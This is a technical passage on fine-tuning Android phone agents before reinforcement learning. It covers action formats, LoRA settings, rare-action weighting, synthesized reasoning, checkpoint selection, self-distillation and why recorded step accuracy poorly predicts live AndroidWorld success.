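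Papoudakis et al. and *AppVLM* avoid the problem by omitting the action that declares a task complete. Instead, AndroidWorld checks for success after every step and ends the attempt once the task is complete. This spares the agent a difficult decision, but tasks that only require it to verify something, such as whether a stopwatch has paused, would count as complete before it did anything, so both exclude them. The agent also gets credit for a finished task even if its next action would have undone it. Outside AndroidWorld, the agent would need another way to determine when to stop.

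**Pressing Enter.** AndroidWorld has an action for the keyboard's Enter key, but AndroidControl does not, so AppVLM leaves it out. The agent must find a search or send button on the screen instead. Listing Enter in the prompt would not be enough to teach it, because no training step would have it as the answer. Li and colleagues' prompt lists three actions that are never the answer in training, including one for reading text from an element. RL can reinforce such an action only if the agent sometimes tries it, so a developer who wants the agent to use Enter should probably add a few demonstrations of it.

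**Typing.** An annotator has to tap a text field before typing into it. Li and colleagues combine the two into one action that contains the text and the field's position. Papoudakis and colleagues and *AppVLM* keep them separate. Combining them saves a step and 4 to 5 seconds of emulator time. Keeping them separate lets the agent see the result of the tap before it types, which could help if the tap missed or the field already contains text. *UI-Mate* goes further than combining the two, since one response can contain several actions that run without a new screenshot in between. The software must convert both the recordings and the live commands to whichever form the developer chooses.

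### Does the agent need demonstrations to learn the format?

Chu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that SFT can supply the format, in a second task unrelated to phones. The model saw four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each number once and equalled 24. When they applied RL to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B without SFT, none of the runs improved. The model wrote long, rambling answers, and software could not extract an equation or a reward from them. But RL improved the model when it followed SFT.

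Chu and colleagues limit this conclusion to base models that follow instructions poorly. They note that the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggests that SFT is unnecessary before RL, but that DeepSeek-R1 was built on a different base model. Their SFT examples showed how to play the game as well as the format, so the experiment does not isolate the format's effect. Comparing a model fine-tuned on correct actions with one fine-tuned on valid but randomly chosen actions could isolate it.

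Li and colleagues' results give a less direct test on phone tasks. They prompted PaLM 2S, a small Google model, with a description of the action format, and it correctly predicted 19.5% of recorded actions from high-level instructions and 45.5% from low-level ones. Fine-tuning on five demonstrations raised those rates to 30.3% and 57.1%. Five demonstrations can't teach a model much about hundreds of apps, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format and other general habits.

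The same explanation fits a stronger model less well. Li and colleagues put five examples in Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt, without any training, and its accuracy on high-level instructions rose from 24.4% to 41.8%. A hundred examples did no better. On low-level instructions, accuracy with five examples stayed at 50.2%. Both kinds of instruction use the same action format, so if the examples had fixed many badly formatted actions, both figures should have risen. The examples more likely taught Gemini how annotators tend to carry out a task.

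Recent base models seem to need even less help with the format. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives a 36.6% success rate on a set of everyday phone tasks for its base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, prompted with examples of action calls. SFT on verified demonstrations raised this to 64.1%. The report attributes the gap partly to the base model's weak grasp of the available actions and partly to its failure to track progress through a task, but these success rates don't show how much each contributed. However, the report also lists a 71.1% success rate on AndroidWorld for the same untuned model. If every task took ten steps and one invalid action ended an attempt, at least 96.6% of the model's actions would have to be valid to reach that rate.

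Paligemma-3B, AppVLM's base model, is at the other extreme. It was trained for image tasks and could not turn instructions into phone commands, and *AppVLM* calls SFT essential for it. After SFT on AndroidControl, the model wrote actions in the correct format but completed only 11.4% of the AndroidWorld tasks used, so most of its remaining failures must have had causes other than formatting.

If a base model does struggle with the format, it can also learn from examples other than expert demonstrations. Before SFT, the BlueLM team trained its model on several million samples, mostly unverified steps from phone tasks, including steps from failed attempts. The team reports that the model reliably wrote valid actions after this stage. A failed attempt can still teach syntax because a tap on the wrong button has the same form as a tap on the right one.

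Constrained decoding needs no examples. At each step, software blocks any token that would break the required format. It can enforce the JSON template and allow only element numbers that exist on the current screen. The resulting action is guaranteed to be executable but may not be sensible. If the model would otherwise have written a paragraph of advice, the action it is forced to produce may be close to a random tap. Constrained decoding also complicates RL, because the training software has to apply the same restrictions when it calculates action probabilities. Otherwise, the update will use different probabilities from those that produced the actions.

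A format learned through SFT can also deteriorate during RL. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that when an update makes a bad action less likely, it makes other tokens more likely, including some that belong in no action. The BlueLM team penalises the agent for moving too far from the SFT model, partly to protect the format. Constrained decoding would keep the actions valid but would not stop the underlying drift in the model's token probabilities.

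Li and colleagues, Papoudakis and colleagues, *AppVLM* and the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* all judge SFT by step accuracy or task success, which leaves the share of invalid actions unknown. Developers can measure this share without an emulator by giving the base model a few hundred recorded screens with the prompt planned for RL, counting the actions that the software rejects, and repeating the test after SFT. If 99% of the base model's actions are already valid, the simplified calculation for ten-step tasks implies that eliminating the invalid ones would raise the success rate by only about a tenth of its current value.

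## Fine-tuning the model and deciding when to stop

SFT raises the probability of each recorded action one token at a time. If the action's tokens are $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the loss for the step is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h, c) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, h, c)$$

Developers normally leave the input tokens (the instruction, screen and history) out of the training loss, so the model learns to generate actions rather than screens.

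In the recorded action `{"action-type":"click","action-extra":8}`, the brackets and field names are the same as in almost every other action, so the model soon predicts them nearly perfectly and they add almost nothing to the loss. Most of the loss comes from the word "click" and the number 8. If the model gives these probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, they add 0.22 and 0.69. For an action that types "basmati rice", each token of the text adds its own term. A single update adjusts the weights for all these terms together, so the model learns the action type, target and typed text as parts of one prediction.

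During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, even where its own predictions would have differed. It therefore learns to choose element 8 after "click", but it isn't trained to continue after a wrong action type. In live use, it has to continue from its own output, including any errors.

### One training run

Papoudakis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices called adapters. In place of a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

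$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in this model, has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-64 adapter for it has about 524,000, or 3% as many. This saves memory because the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, stores extra numbers for every weight it trains. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour.

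| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rank $r$ | 64 | The size of each adapter |
| $\alpha$ | 32 | The strength of the adapter, here scaled by 32/64 = 0.5 |
| Dropout | 0.05 | The share of adapter inputs set to zero at random during training, to discourage memorisation |
| Epochs | 3 | The number of passes through the demonstrations |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, falling linearly to 0 | The size of each weight change |
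| Batch size | 64 | The number of recorded steps behind each update |

With AndroidControl's 74,722 training steps, these settings give about 1,170 updates per epoch and 3,500 in total. Xu and colleagues started with a learning rate one-tenth as high and trained for two epochs in each SFT stage.

The falling learning rate complicates early stopping. At the end of the first epoch, the rate is still two-thirds of its starting value, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from that point differs from the final model of a one-epoch run, in which the rate falls to zero. A developer who finds that one epoch works best should probably retrain with a one-epoch schedule.

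### Frequent and rare actions

Every recorded step counts equally, so common actions contribute most of the loss. In the data *GUI-Libra* describes, clicks make up about 60% of steps. Suppose 60% of a dataset's steps are clicks and 0.2% are long presses, as in AndroidControl. If the model gives correct clicks a probability of 0.9 and correct long presses 0.01, clicks still contribute almost seven times as much to the average loss, although the model already handles them well. With batches of 64 steps, a long press appears about once every eight updates.

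Similar opening steps are also overrepresented in demonstrations. First steps make up 18% of AndroidControl's training steps, and many of them just open an app. *GUI-Libra* describes removing some early steps from its RL data because many recordings begin on similar screens. The same could be done with SFT data.

A developer can multiply the loss on rare actions by a weight or show those examples more often. Suppose that on a certain kind of screen, a long press is right 2% of the time and a tap is right otherwise. A well-fitted model gives the long press a probability of 0.02. With a weight of 10 on long presses, it gives

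$$\frac{10 \times 0.02}{10 \times 0.02 + 0.98} \approx 0.17$$

The chance that at least one of eight rollouts includes a long press on that screen then rises from 15% to 77%, which gives RL something to reinforce. But the agent now tries a long press on about one in six visits where a tap would have been right.

Neither method adds information. If each of AndroidControl's 150 or so long presses appeared 50 times per epoch, the model would train on each one 150 times over three epochs and might memorise those screens. However heavily these examples are weighted, the model can't learn uses of the long press that the recordings lack.

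*GUI-Libra* presents RL as a remedy for rare actions, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues doubt that their agent would discover how to use long presses correctly through exploration. These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of RL. GUI-Libra's RL rewards the model for matching recorded actions, so each rare action in the data still provides a target. In online RL, the agent has to try the action itself and then complete the task to earn a reward.

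### Adding reasoning to recorded actions

AndroidControl's step-by-step notes are too short to teach an agent much reasoning. *GUI-Libra* reports that they average 11 tokens of explanation per step, compared with 210 in its own dataset, where a language model wrote the reasoning.

For each recorded step, Xu and colleagues had an existing model propose several pairs of reasoning and action, without showing it the recorded action. They kept the pairs whose action matched the recorded one and fine-tuned a model on them. The new model then proposed more pairs, and they added the best matching explanation for each step to the training set for the next round. Before this stage, they had fine-tuned on 97,900 steps without reasoning. The reasoning stage used 23,600 steps. The data came from AndroidControl and their own collection, which combined human recordings with successful attempts by models.

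*GUI-Libra* instead shows the recorded action to the model that writes the reasoning, although that model may choose a different action if it can justify one. Another model then attempts each step ten times, and the pipeline drops steps where fewer than three attempts match the recorded action. Finally, a larger model draws a box around the target described in the text, and the pipeline drops steps where the recorded tap falls outside the box. These two filters kept 81,000 of 170,000 steps.

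An explanation written to fit an action that is already known may omit the comparison that would have led to the right button, or rely on a detail that matters only in hindsight. An agent trained on such explanations might learn to write confidently without learning to choose better actions.

Hiding the answer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model can reach the right action by luck. If each proposal has a 20% chance of being a correct guess, at least one of eight will match 83% of the time. A matching action shows that the reasoning was compatible with the right choice, not that it was sound. Sampling fewer proposals, or requiring several to match, would make lucky matches rarer.

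Matching also removes the steps that the proposing model most often gets wrong, which may include the rare actions and unfamiliar screens where reasoning would help most. Repeating the process recovers some of them as the model improves. But some matches fail because the data is wrong. *GUI-Libra* estimates that roughly 20% of AndroidControl steps have the wrong action type or location. The filter can't distinguish a hard step from a mislabelled one, so it makes sense to check a sample of the rejected steps by hand. First training on all the steps without reasoning, as Xu and colleagues did, at least keeps the hard ones in the data.

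Experiments in *GUI-Libra* with a 3-billion-parameter model suggest that the reasoning helps the agent act. After SFT, the model completed 13.0% of AndroidWorld tasks when it wrote reasoning and 8.7%, or about five fewer tasks, when prompted to skip it. A version trained without reasoning completed 5.2%, about nine fewer tasks than the model that wrote reasoning. On recorded web steps, however, skipping the reasoning raised accuracy from 32.0% to 37.1%, so a developer who tested the model only on recordings might have removed text that helped it in live use. A more direct test would replace the model's reasoning with text that supports pressing a different button and check whether the action changes.

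Long reasoning also takes up much of the loss. *GUI-Libra* therefore gives different weights to the reasoning, the coordinates and the rest of the action:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(\text{reasoning}) + 2\log \pi_\theta(\text{action}) + 4\log \pi_\theta(\text{coordinates})}{n_{\text{reasoning}} + 2\,n_{\text{action}} + 4\,n_{\text{coordinates}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in each part, and each part's probability depends on the input and the parts before it. If a response has 210 reasoning tokens, 60 action tokens and 10 coordinate tokens, the weights raise the coordinates' share of the total from about 4% to 11%.

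The training data also included a second copy of each step with the reasoning removed. Ordinary SFT on reasoning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's AndroidWorld success rate from 3.5% to 5.2%. Adding the copies without reasoning raised it to 11.3%, and adding the weights raised it to 13.0%. The last increase is only about two tasks, so the evidence is stronger for mixing the two kinds of example than for using the weights.

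### Why a higher imitation score can mislead

Training loss nearly always falls with more epochs, so it can't show when to stop. Step accuracy on held-out recordings is a better guide, but it counts valid alternative actions as errors. In the *GUI-Libra* experiments, the full method had slightly lower accuracy than ordinary SFT on AndroidControl's high-level instructions (44.5% versus 45.7%), but more than doubled live success. RL lowered the AndroidControl accuracy of Xu and colleagues' larger model by 3.6 percentage points while raising its AndroidWorld success rate by 14 points.

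SFT can also make the model's actions less varied, which is a problem for RL. Suppose an agent can find a note through either a search icon or a menu, and the demonstrator used the icon. Early in SFT, the model might give the icon a probability of 0.6 and the menu 0.4. Each further pass over the recording lowers the loss by moving probability to the icon, even though the menu would work as well, and the model might end at 0.99 and 0.01.

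If the icon fails in a new app, the agent needs to try the menu. When the menu has a probability of 0.4, there is a 98% chance that at least one of eight rollouts will try it. At 0.01, the chance is 8%. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is the usual measure of this variety, and it falls from 0.67 to 0.06 as the menu's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.01. Step accuracy stays the same because the icon remains the model's top choice.

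Loss on held-out demonstrations can reveal such overconfidence. Suppose two models both rank the recorded action first at 70% of steps and second at the other 30%. If one always gives its top two choices probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its average loss is 0.61, while if the other gives them 0.99 and 0.01, its average loss is 1.39. Held-out loss can therefore rise while step accuracy stays flat or improves.

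More randomness isn't always better, since a base model's variety includes invalid actions and pointless taps. RL needs variety among actions that might work. A useful measure is pass@$k$, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in $k$ attempts. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$, the difference between pass@3 and pass@1 on that task is, on average,

$$1 - (1-p)^3 - p$$

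The gap is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and positive in between. A large gap therefore means that on many tasks, a GRPO group would contain both successes and failures.

In *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on attempts by Kimi-K3, a stronger model, rather than on human demonstrations. On AndroidWorld, SFT raised pass@1 from 40.5% to 50.9% but pass@3 only from 55.2% to 56.9%, so the gap between them fell from 14.7 points to 6.0. SFT made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already complete sometimes, but added few new ones. On MobileWorld, a harder set of phone tasks, the gap grew slightly, from 6.0 points to 6.8, so SFT does not always reduce the variety of an agent's attempts.

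### What happens when RL starts from different checkpoints

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) tested when to stop SFT. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempt web tasks and used its successful attempts as demonstrations for an 8-billion-parameter one. They saved checkpoints at regular intervals during SFT and started a separate GRPO run from each. They also trained 1,370 configurations and resampled the results to estimate which settings worked best.

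The best results came from switching from SFT to RL early, but not immediately. On MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, this approach needed about 6 exaFLOPs ($6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) to match the best score of SFT alone on unfamiliar tasks, while SFT alone needed about 11. The final success rates on those tasks were 43.5% for RL alone, 56.7% for SFT alone and 63.3% for SFT followed by RL. On unfamiliar tasks in WorkArena, which uses business software, the rates were 11.5%, 26.4% and 28.8%, respectively. The last two differ by only 2.4 points and each has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

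The model's entropy fell sharply at the start of SFT, then declined slowly. If other models follow the same pattern, stopping after two epochs rather than three would preserve little extra variety, because most of the drop in entropy would already have happened. More random sampling did not help either, as a fairly low temperature of 0.25 gave the best results among those tested, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.

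The savings in computation don't carry over directly to an agent trained on AndroidControl. Vattikonda and colleagues counted the computation for the teacher's attempts, even the failed ones, as part of SFT. AndroidControl already exists, so another epoch requires only the computation for training. A count of arithmetic operations also leaves out the time spent waiting for phone emulators. Both differences favour more SFT than the web results suggest. The evidence is also narrow, since all the RL runs in the comparison branched from a single strong SFT run, and most MiniWoB++ tasks take only two to five steps.

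The broadest evidence on whether SFT scores predict results after RL comes from mathematics. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments with Llama 3, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3 models that took more than a million GPU-hours. High scores after SFT often failed to predict high scores after GRPO, and training on simpler or repeated data tended to give higher SFT scores. Loss on held-out examples and pass@$k$ with a large $k$ were better predictors than the SFT score. They improved two measures of predictive accuracy by up to 0.5, roughly doubling them in the best cases. The paper leaves agents to future work, but held-out loss and pass@$k$ are the measures that would reveal the overconfidence in the search-icon example.

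### Choosing a checkpoint

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers three signals for choosing a checkpoint when validation data is limited: the accuracy of its answers, its loss, and how often its answers agree with those of other checkpoints from the same run. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer could use unlabelled AndroidWorld screens. But agreement favours checkpoints that give the most common answer, so it is a doubtful guide to how varied a checkpoint's answers are.

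Live success is the closest measure of what matters, but it is noisy. For an agent that completes 22% of tasks, one attempt at each of 80 tasks gives a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a 3-point difference between checkpoints could easily be noise. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) could use 900 validation episodes to choose checkpoints, separate from its 900 test episodes, because its tasks were short exercises, such as dragging a shape into its outline. At a success rate of 50%, 900 episodes give a standard error of 1.7 points.

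For a phone agent, a reasonable compromise is to save a checkpoint every half epoch and measure its loss on demonstrations from apps left out of training. The developer can then run the best two or three on live practice tasks, with eight attempts at each, and prefer the checkpoint that completes the most tasks at least once. At the average length of Papoudakis and colleagues' RL attempts, 80 tasks would take about 11 hours of emulator time per checkpoint, or under an hour and a half on eight emulators, compared with 28 to 35 hours for the full RL run. The chosen checkpoint then needs a fresh test, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates how well the model performs.

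This procedure can't find a skill that every checkpoint lacks. Papoudakis and colleagues note that their RL method depends heavily on the quality of the SFT model and can't learn kinds of interaction that the model lacks and that don't occur during exploration.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

On-policy self-distillation is an alternative to plain imitation that trains the model on its own live attempts. A stronger model gives advice, and the model being trained learns to act as if it had received that advice. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each step of an attempt works as follows.

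1. The model reads the instruction, screen and history, and writes its reasoning and action.
2. Kimi-K3 examines the same situation and writes advice about what to do.
3. The model being trained reads the advice and assigns new probabilities to the tokens in its original response.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the advice towards its probabilities with it.

The loss at token position $j$ is the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_j^{\text{without}} \,\|\, p_j^{\text{with}})$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In one example, the model had written "switch" as part of a wrong decision. The word's probability was 0.68 without the advice and 0.43 with it, so training made it less likely. Kimi-K3 also looked at the next screen and advised on what to remember, such as a phone number needed later.

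SFT gives the model one correct token at each position, on screens that the demonstrator reached. Self-distillation uses screens that the model reached itself, which addresses the drift away from recorded screens that limits imitation. It also gives the model a probability for every possible token, so it doesn't have to treat every alternative to the recorded action as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods using the same training tasks and the same stronger model.

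| Training | Pass@1 on AndroidWorld | Pass@3 on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.5% | 55.2% |
| SFT on Kimi-K3's attempts | 50.9% | 56.9% |
| Self-distillation with only the correct action as advice | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Full method | 67.2% | 79.3% |

The gap between the full method (67.2%) and SFT (50.9%) overstates the effect of self-distillation, because the full method begins with a round of RL. In that round, Kimi-K3 found mistakes in the model's attempts at 400 tasks and explained how to correct them, and the model practised those steps with and without the explanations. Self-distillation without this round reached 55.2%, only 4.3 points (about five tasks) above SFT, and the round of RL alone reached 49.1%. Most of the advantage therefore came from combining the two, perhaps because the model first had to learn to use advice.

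Success also depended on the quality of the advice, ranging from 57.8% to 63.7% when three other models wrote it. Giving one piece of advice for a whole attempt, instead of separate advice for each step, reduced success to 51.7%. Using only the correct action as advice did no better than SFT, which suggests a developer can't get the same benefit by turning AndroidControl's recorded actions into hints.

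The comparison used the same tasks and advising model for both methods, but didn't hold total resource use constant. SFT can reuse a fixed set of recordings, while self-distillation needs live emulators and new advice on every step the model takes. Training also used AndroidWorld's emulator environment, so the results probably don't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar apps.

For a developer with emulators and a capable advising model, the pass@3 results are at least as interesting as the headline figure. After the full method, pass@3 was 12.1 points higher than pass@1, twice the gap after SFT, so the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more tasks. That should make it a better starting point for online RL, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

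## Testing the fine-tuned agent before reinforcement learning

A developer can measure the fine-tuned agent's step accuracy on recorded screens or its task success in a live environment. The recorded test takes far fewer resources because it needs no emulator. But it can rank agents in the wrong order, so it can't replace a live test before RL.

To measure step accuracy, software gives the model an instruction, a recorded screen and the demonstrator's earlier actions, then compares the model's next action with the demonstrator's. It moves on to the next recorded screen whether or not the model was right. Scoring rules vary so much that step accuracies from different studies are hard to compare. For example, three papers report different accuracies for the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AndroidControl's high-level instructions. *GUI-Libra* reports 46.5% on a small sample with corrected labels. *UI-S1*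 (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports 52.7%. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.4% after leaving out the steps that open an app.

The live test checks the result, regardless of the steps the agent took. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025) uses code written for each task to inspect the state of the phone. If the task is to send a text message, for example, the code checks the phone's message database for the right number and wording. Each of the 116 task templates is filled in with random details, such as names and dates, so one template can produce a huge number of tasks.

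### Higher step accuracy, fewer completed tasks

*AppVLM* compares two models fine-tuned on AndroidControl. AppVLM-base has 3 billion parameters and reads screenshots, while Llama-3 has 8 billion and reads text. The third agent in the table, T3A, prompts GPT-4o and was not trained on AndroidControl.

| Agent | Step accuracy on familiar AndroidControl data | Success in AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
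| AppVLM-base | 73.9% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 17.5% |
| T3A | 56.1% | 41.9% |

The ranking on live tasks is the exact reverse of the ranking on recordings. T3A could operate the phone, but its actions often differed from the annotators' because it had no chance to learn their habits, such as waiting after opening an app.

The evidence for ranking Llama-3 above AppVLM-base is weaker than it looks in the table. Each agent attempted 82 tasks three times, with different random details, so the percentages correspond to 43 successes for Llama-3 and 28 for AppVLM-base, out of 246 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, the difference would be just under two standard errors. Most of the successes (36 and 25) came from easy tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer ones. T3A's lead over both agents is far too large to be chance.

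### Why multiplying step accuracies doesn't work

A tempting shortcut is to multiply the accuracy of each step. On apps missing from its training data, AppVLM-base had a step accuracy of 65.4%. If a task takes five steps, every step must match and errors are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.654^5 \approx 0.12$$

This is close to the measured 11.4%, but the match is a coincidence. Llama-3's step accuracy on unseen apps was 57.1%, which gives an estimate of 6%, about a third of its measured 17.5%. The calculation therefore ranks Llama-3 below the other agent, although Llama-3 scored higher. Several of the calculation's assumptions are false.

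**Tasks differ in length.** AndroidControl demonstrations average about five steps, but many AndroidWorld tasks need more than ten. Papoudakis and colleagues count nine that need more than 20 steps even when done perfectly, and one that needs 60. For a ten-step task, the formula gives AppVLM-base a 1.4% chance of success. Variation in length around the same average, however, raises the expected success rate. If half the tasks took two steps and half took eight, the average would still be five, but the expected success rate would be 23% because the agent would complete many of the short ones.

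**More than one action may be correct at a given step.** Suppose a third of AppVLM-base's mismatches were valid alternatives, such as reaching a page through a menu instead of a search. Its true accuracy would be about 77%, and the five-step estimate would rise to 27%. Errors in the recordings also make measured accuracy too low. If a fifth of the recorded actions are wrong, as *GUI-Libra* estimates for AndroidControl, an agent that always acted correctly would match only about 80% of them. The formula would then give it a 33% chance of completing a five-step task.

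**Agents can undo some errors.** In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) took failed AndroidWorld attempts, found the first mistake in each, restored the phone to its state just before or just after that mistake, and had other agents take over. In 312 such cases, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct completed 36.9% of the tasks when it took over before the mistake and 29.5% when it took over after it. Lim and colleagues chose only mistakes that an agent could recover from, so the results understate the damage of mistakes in general.

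**Errors are not independent.** One wrong tap makes others more likely, which is the drift behind the worst-case bound cited by Hu and colleagues. To derive the bound, suppose an agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it remains on the demonstrated path, and gets every later step wrong once it has left. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

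If each error also makes every later step wrong, an agent with a 1% error rate takes about 2 wrong steps on average in a 20-step task, compared with 0.2 if each error affected only its own step. A step accuracy test can't detect this problem because it puts the model back on the demonstrator's path after every prediction.

*GUI-Libra* combines drift and valid alternatives in a single lower bound on live success:

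$$\text{success} \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

Here $M$ is the average probability that the model gives the recorded action on recorded screens, and $\eta$ is the average probability it gives to other valid actions. $C$ measures drift as the largest factor by which the agent visits any state more often than the recordings do. For a five-step task with $M + \eta = 0.95$, the bound guarantees only 75% success, even with no drift ($C = 1$). With $M + \eta = 0.654$, it is negative and guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the recordings include every state the agent reaches, which isn't true for an agent working in new apps. It is therefore more useful for showing why a score on recordings can mislead than for predicting live success.

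### How well recorded tests predict live success

Step accuracy partly predicts live success. Lu and colleagues found that, across a range of models, it accounted for about 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld success ($R^2 = 0.470$). One model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, had a step accuracy of 69.2% but completed only 16.4% of the live tasks.

They also devised a test on recorded tasks that is closer to live use. The model's history contains its own earlier reasoning and actions instead of the demonstrator's. The test moves to the next recorded screen as long as the model's action matches the recorded one, and ends at the first mismatch. The score combines the share of each task the model completed with the share of tasks it finished. The $R^2$ between this score and AndroidWorld success was 0.934.

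Qu and colleagues tested a similar method that, when the model's action doesn't match the recorded one, puts the recorded action into the history and continues instead of stopping. Across six models, its scores tracked AndroidWorld success more closely than ordinary step accuracy did. Six models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely, but both studies suggest that using a model's own history makes a recorded test more realistic.

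A high overall correlation doesn't guarantee the right choice between two particular models. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT and another on the same data with offline RL, which rewards the model for matching recorded actions.

| Training | Step accuracy | Tasks finished in the own-history test | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| SFT | 56.1% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
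| Offline RL | 59.0% | 10.5% | 15.7% |

The offline RL model scored higher on both recorded tests, but the SFT model completed about seven more of the 116 live tasks. A difference of seven tasks could be due to chance if it comes from a single run. Even so, a developer relying on either recorded test would have had no reason to pick the SFT model.

The relationship between recorded and live scores also depends on how far training has moved a model from the demonstrations. *GUI-Libra* finds a correlation of 0.76 ($R^2$ of about 0.58) across checkpoints saved during RL. The correlation was 0.89 for runs with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model and 0.63 for runs without one. These figures don't directly measure how well the test works for SFT checkpoints, but they suggest that step accuracy becomes less reliable as RL proceeds, which makes it a poor way to track progress once RL begins.

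The own-history test takes little compute and can be used to discard weak checkpoints of an agent fine-tuned on AndroidControl. However, it counts valid alternative actions as errors, and it ends at the first mismatch, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would have recovered.

### The same agent can score very differently

A live score depends on the test setup, including the choice of tasks, as well as the agent. Papoudakis and colleagues used 80 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and *AppVLM* used 82. Both excluded free-form drawing, question-answering and verification tasks. This left a harder mix, since easy tasks make up 53% of the full benchmark but 46% of AppVLM's subset. But it also removed tasks that the agents had no means of doing. If the 34 tasks left out of AppVLM's subset counted as failures, AppVLM-base's score would fall from 11.4% to 8.0% and Llama-3's from 17.5% to 12.4%.

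Both setups also checked for success after every step, whereas agents in *GUI-Libra* had to end each attempt themselves within 20 steps, so the scores are hard to compare. Papoudakis and colleagues count nine tasks that cannot be completed within 20 steps.

Even similar setups can give different results. Papoudakis and colleagues' SFT agent completed 22.1% of their tasks, while the Llama-3 agent in *AppVLM*, which has the same lead authors, completed 17.5%. Both are text-only Llama-3 models fine-tuned on AndroidControl with LoRA. The task subsets differ by only two tasks, too few to explain the whole gap, which may come from differences in the input, training or software.

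The range is wider for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues list its AndroidWorld success rate as 27.6%. Lu and colleagues give 22.0%, but only 14.9% with their own prompt. *GUI-Libra* reports 7.8%, or 15.7% when the model also writes a summary after each step. These differences matter when deciding whether a base model needs SFT. With GRPO groups of eight, up to 92% of groups contain both successes and failures at a 27.6% success rate, but at most 48% do at 7.8%. A developer therefore has to measure the base model in the software that will run RL, since a published score may come from a very different setup.

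Reported scores for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another phone agent, vary in the same way. *UI-Mem* (2026) reports 30.0%, while *GUI-Libra* reports 16.5%. Lim and colleagues measured 24.1% on a standard emulator and 21.6% on one running in a Docker container, a self-contained software package. They also re-measured many other published agents on all 116 tasks, with mixed results.

| Agent | Published success | Re-measured in Docker |
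|---|---|---|
| FinalRun | 97.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9% | 54.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 51.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6% | 54.3% |

One run of 116 tasks has a standard error of up to 4.6 points, so the last two differences could easily be noise, but the first three are too large for that. The Docker container alone can't explain those three either, since MAI-UI-8B also fell to 61.2% on the standard emulator. But the container can greatly affect some models' results. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct completed 56 tasks on the standard emulator and 27 in Docker.

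### Where AndroidWorld stands now

The best systems complete almost every task in AndroidWorld. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* that its public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% on 9 November 2026, each from a single trial. Their own system, which divides every task among five language-model agents, averaged 98.0% over three runs with new random task details. Rawles and colleagues measured a human success rate of 80.0%.

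The scores of 11.4%, 17.5% and 22.1% after SFT therefore describe small models trained in 2025 on demonstrations from other apps, not what phone agents can do now. Much of the difference between these models and current agents comes from the main model and the software around it. On 90 of the tasks, an early version of Favreau and colleagues' system completed 79.4%, while a single agent with the same main model but none of the added mechanisms completed 41.7%. When a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, made the decisions, the system completed 10.0%.

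AndroidWorld remains useful for studying SFT because small models still have plenty of room to improve on it. It is less useful for comparing the best systems because a difference of one or two tasks between them may be due to luck.

### A minimum test before RL

The test before RL should use the same prompt, step limit, emulator and success check as the RL run. It should also use the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the agent's choices are. Papoudakis and colleagues found that their final agent succeeded slightly less often in training than in evaluation, which they attribute to the higher temperature used in training.

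The first thing to measure is the rate of valid actions on screens that the agent reaches by itself. An agent that writes valid actions on recorded screens may start writing invalid ones after it gets lost. If the software rejects none of 300 actions, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rejection rate is below 1%, assuming the errors are independent.

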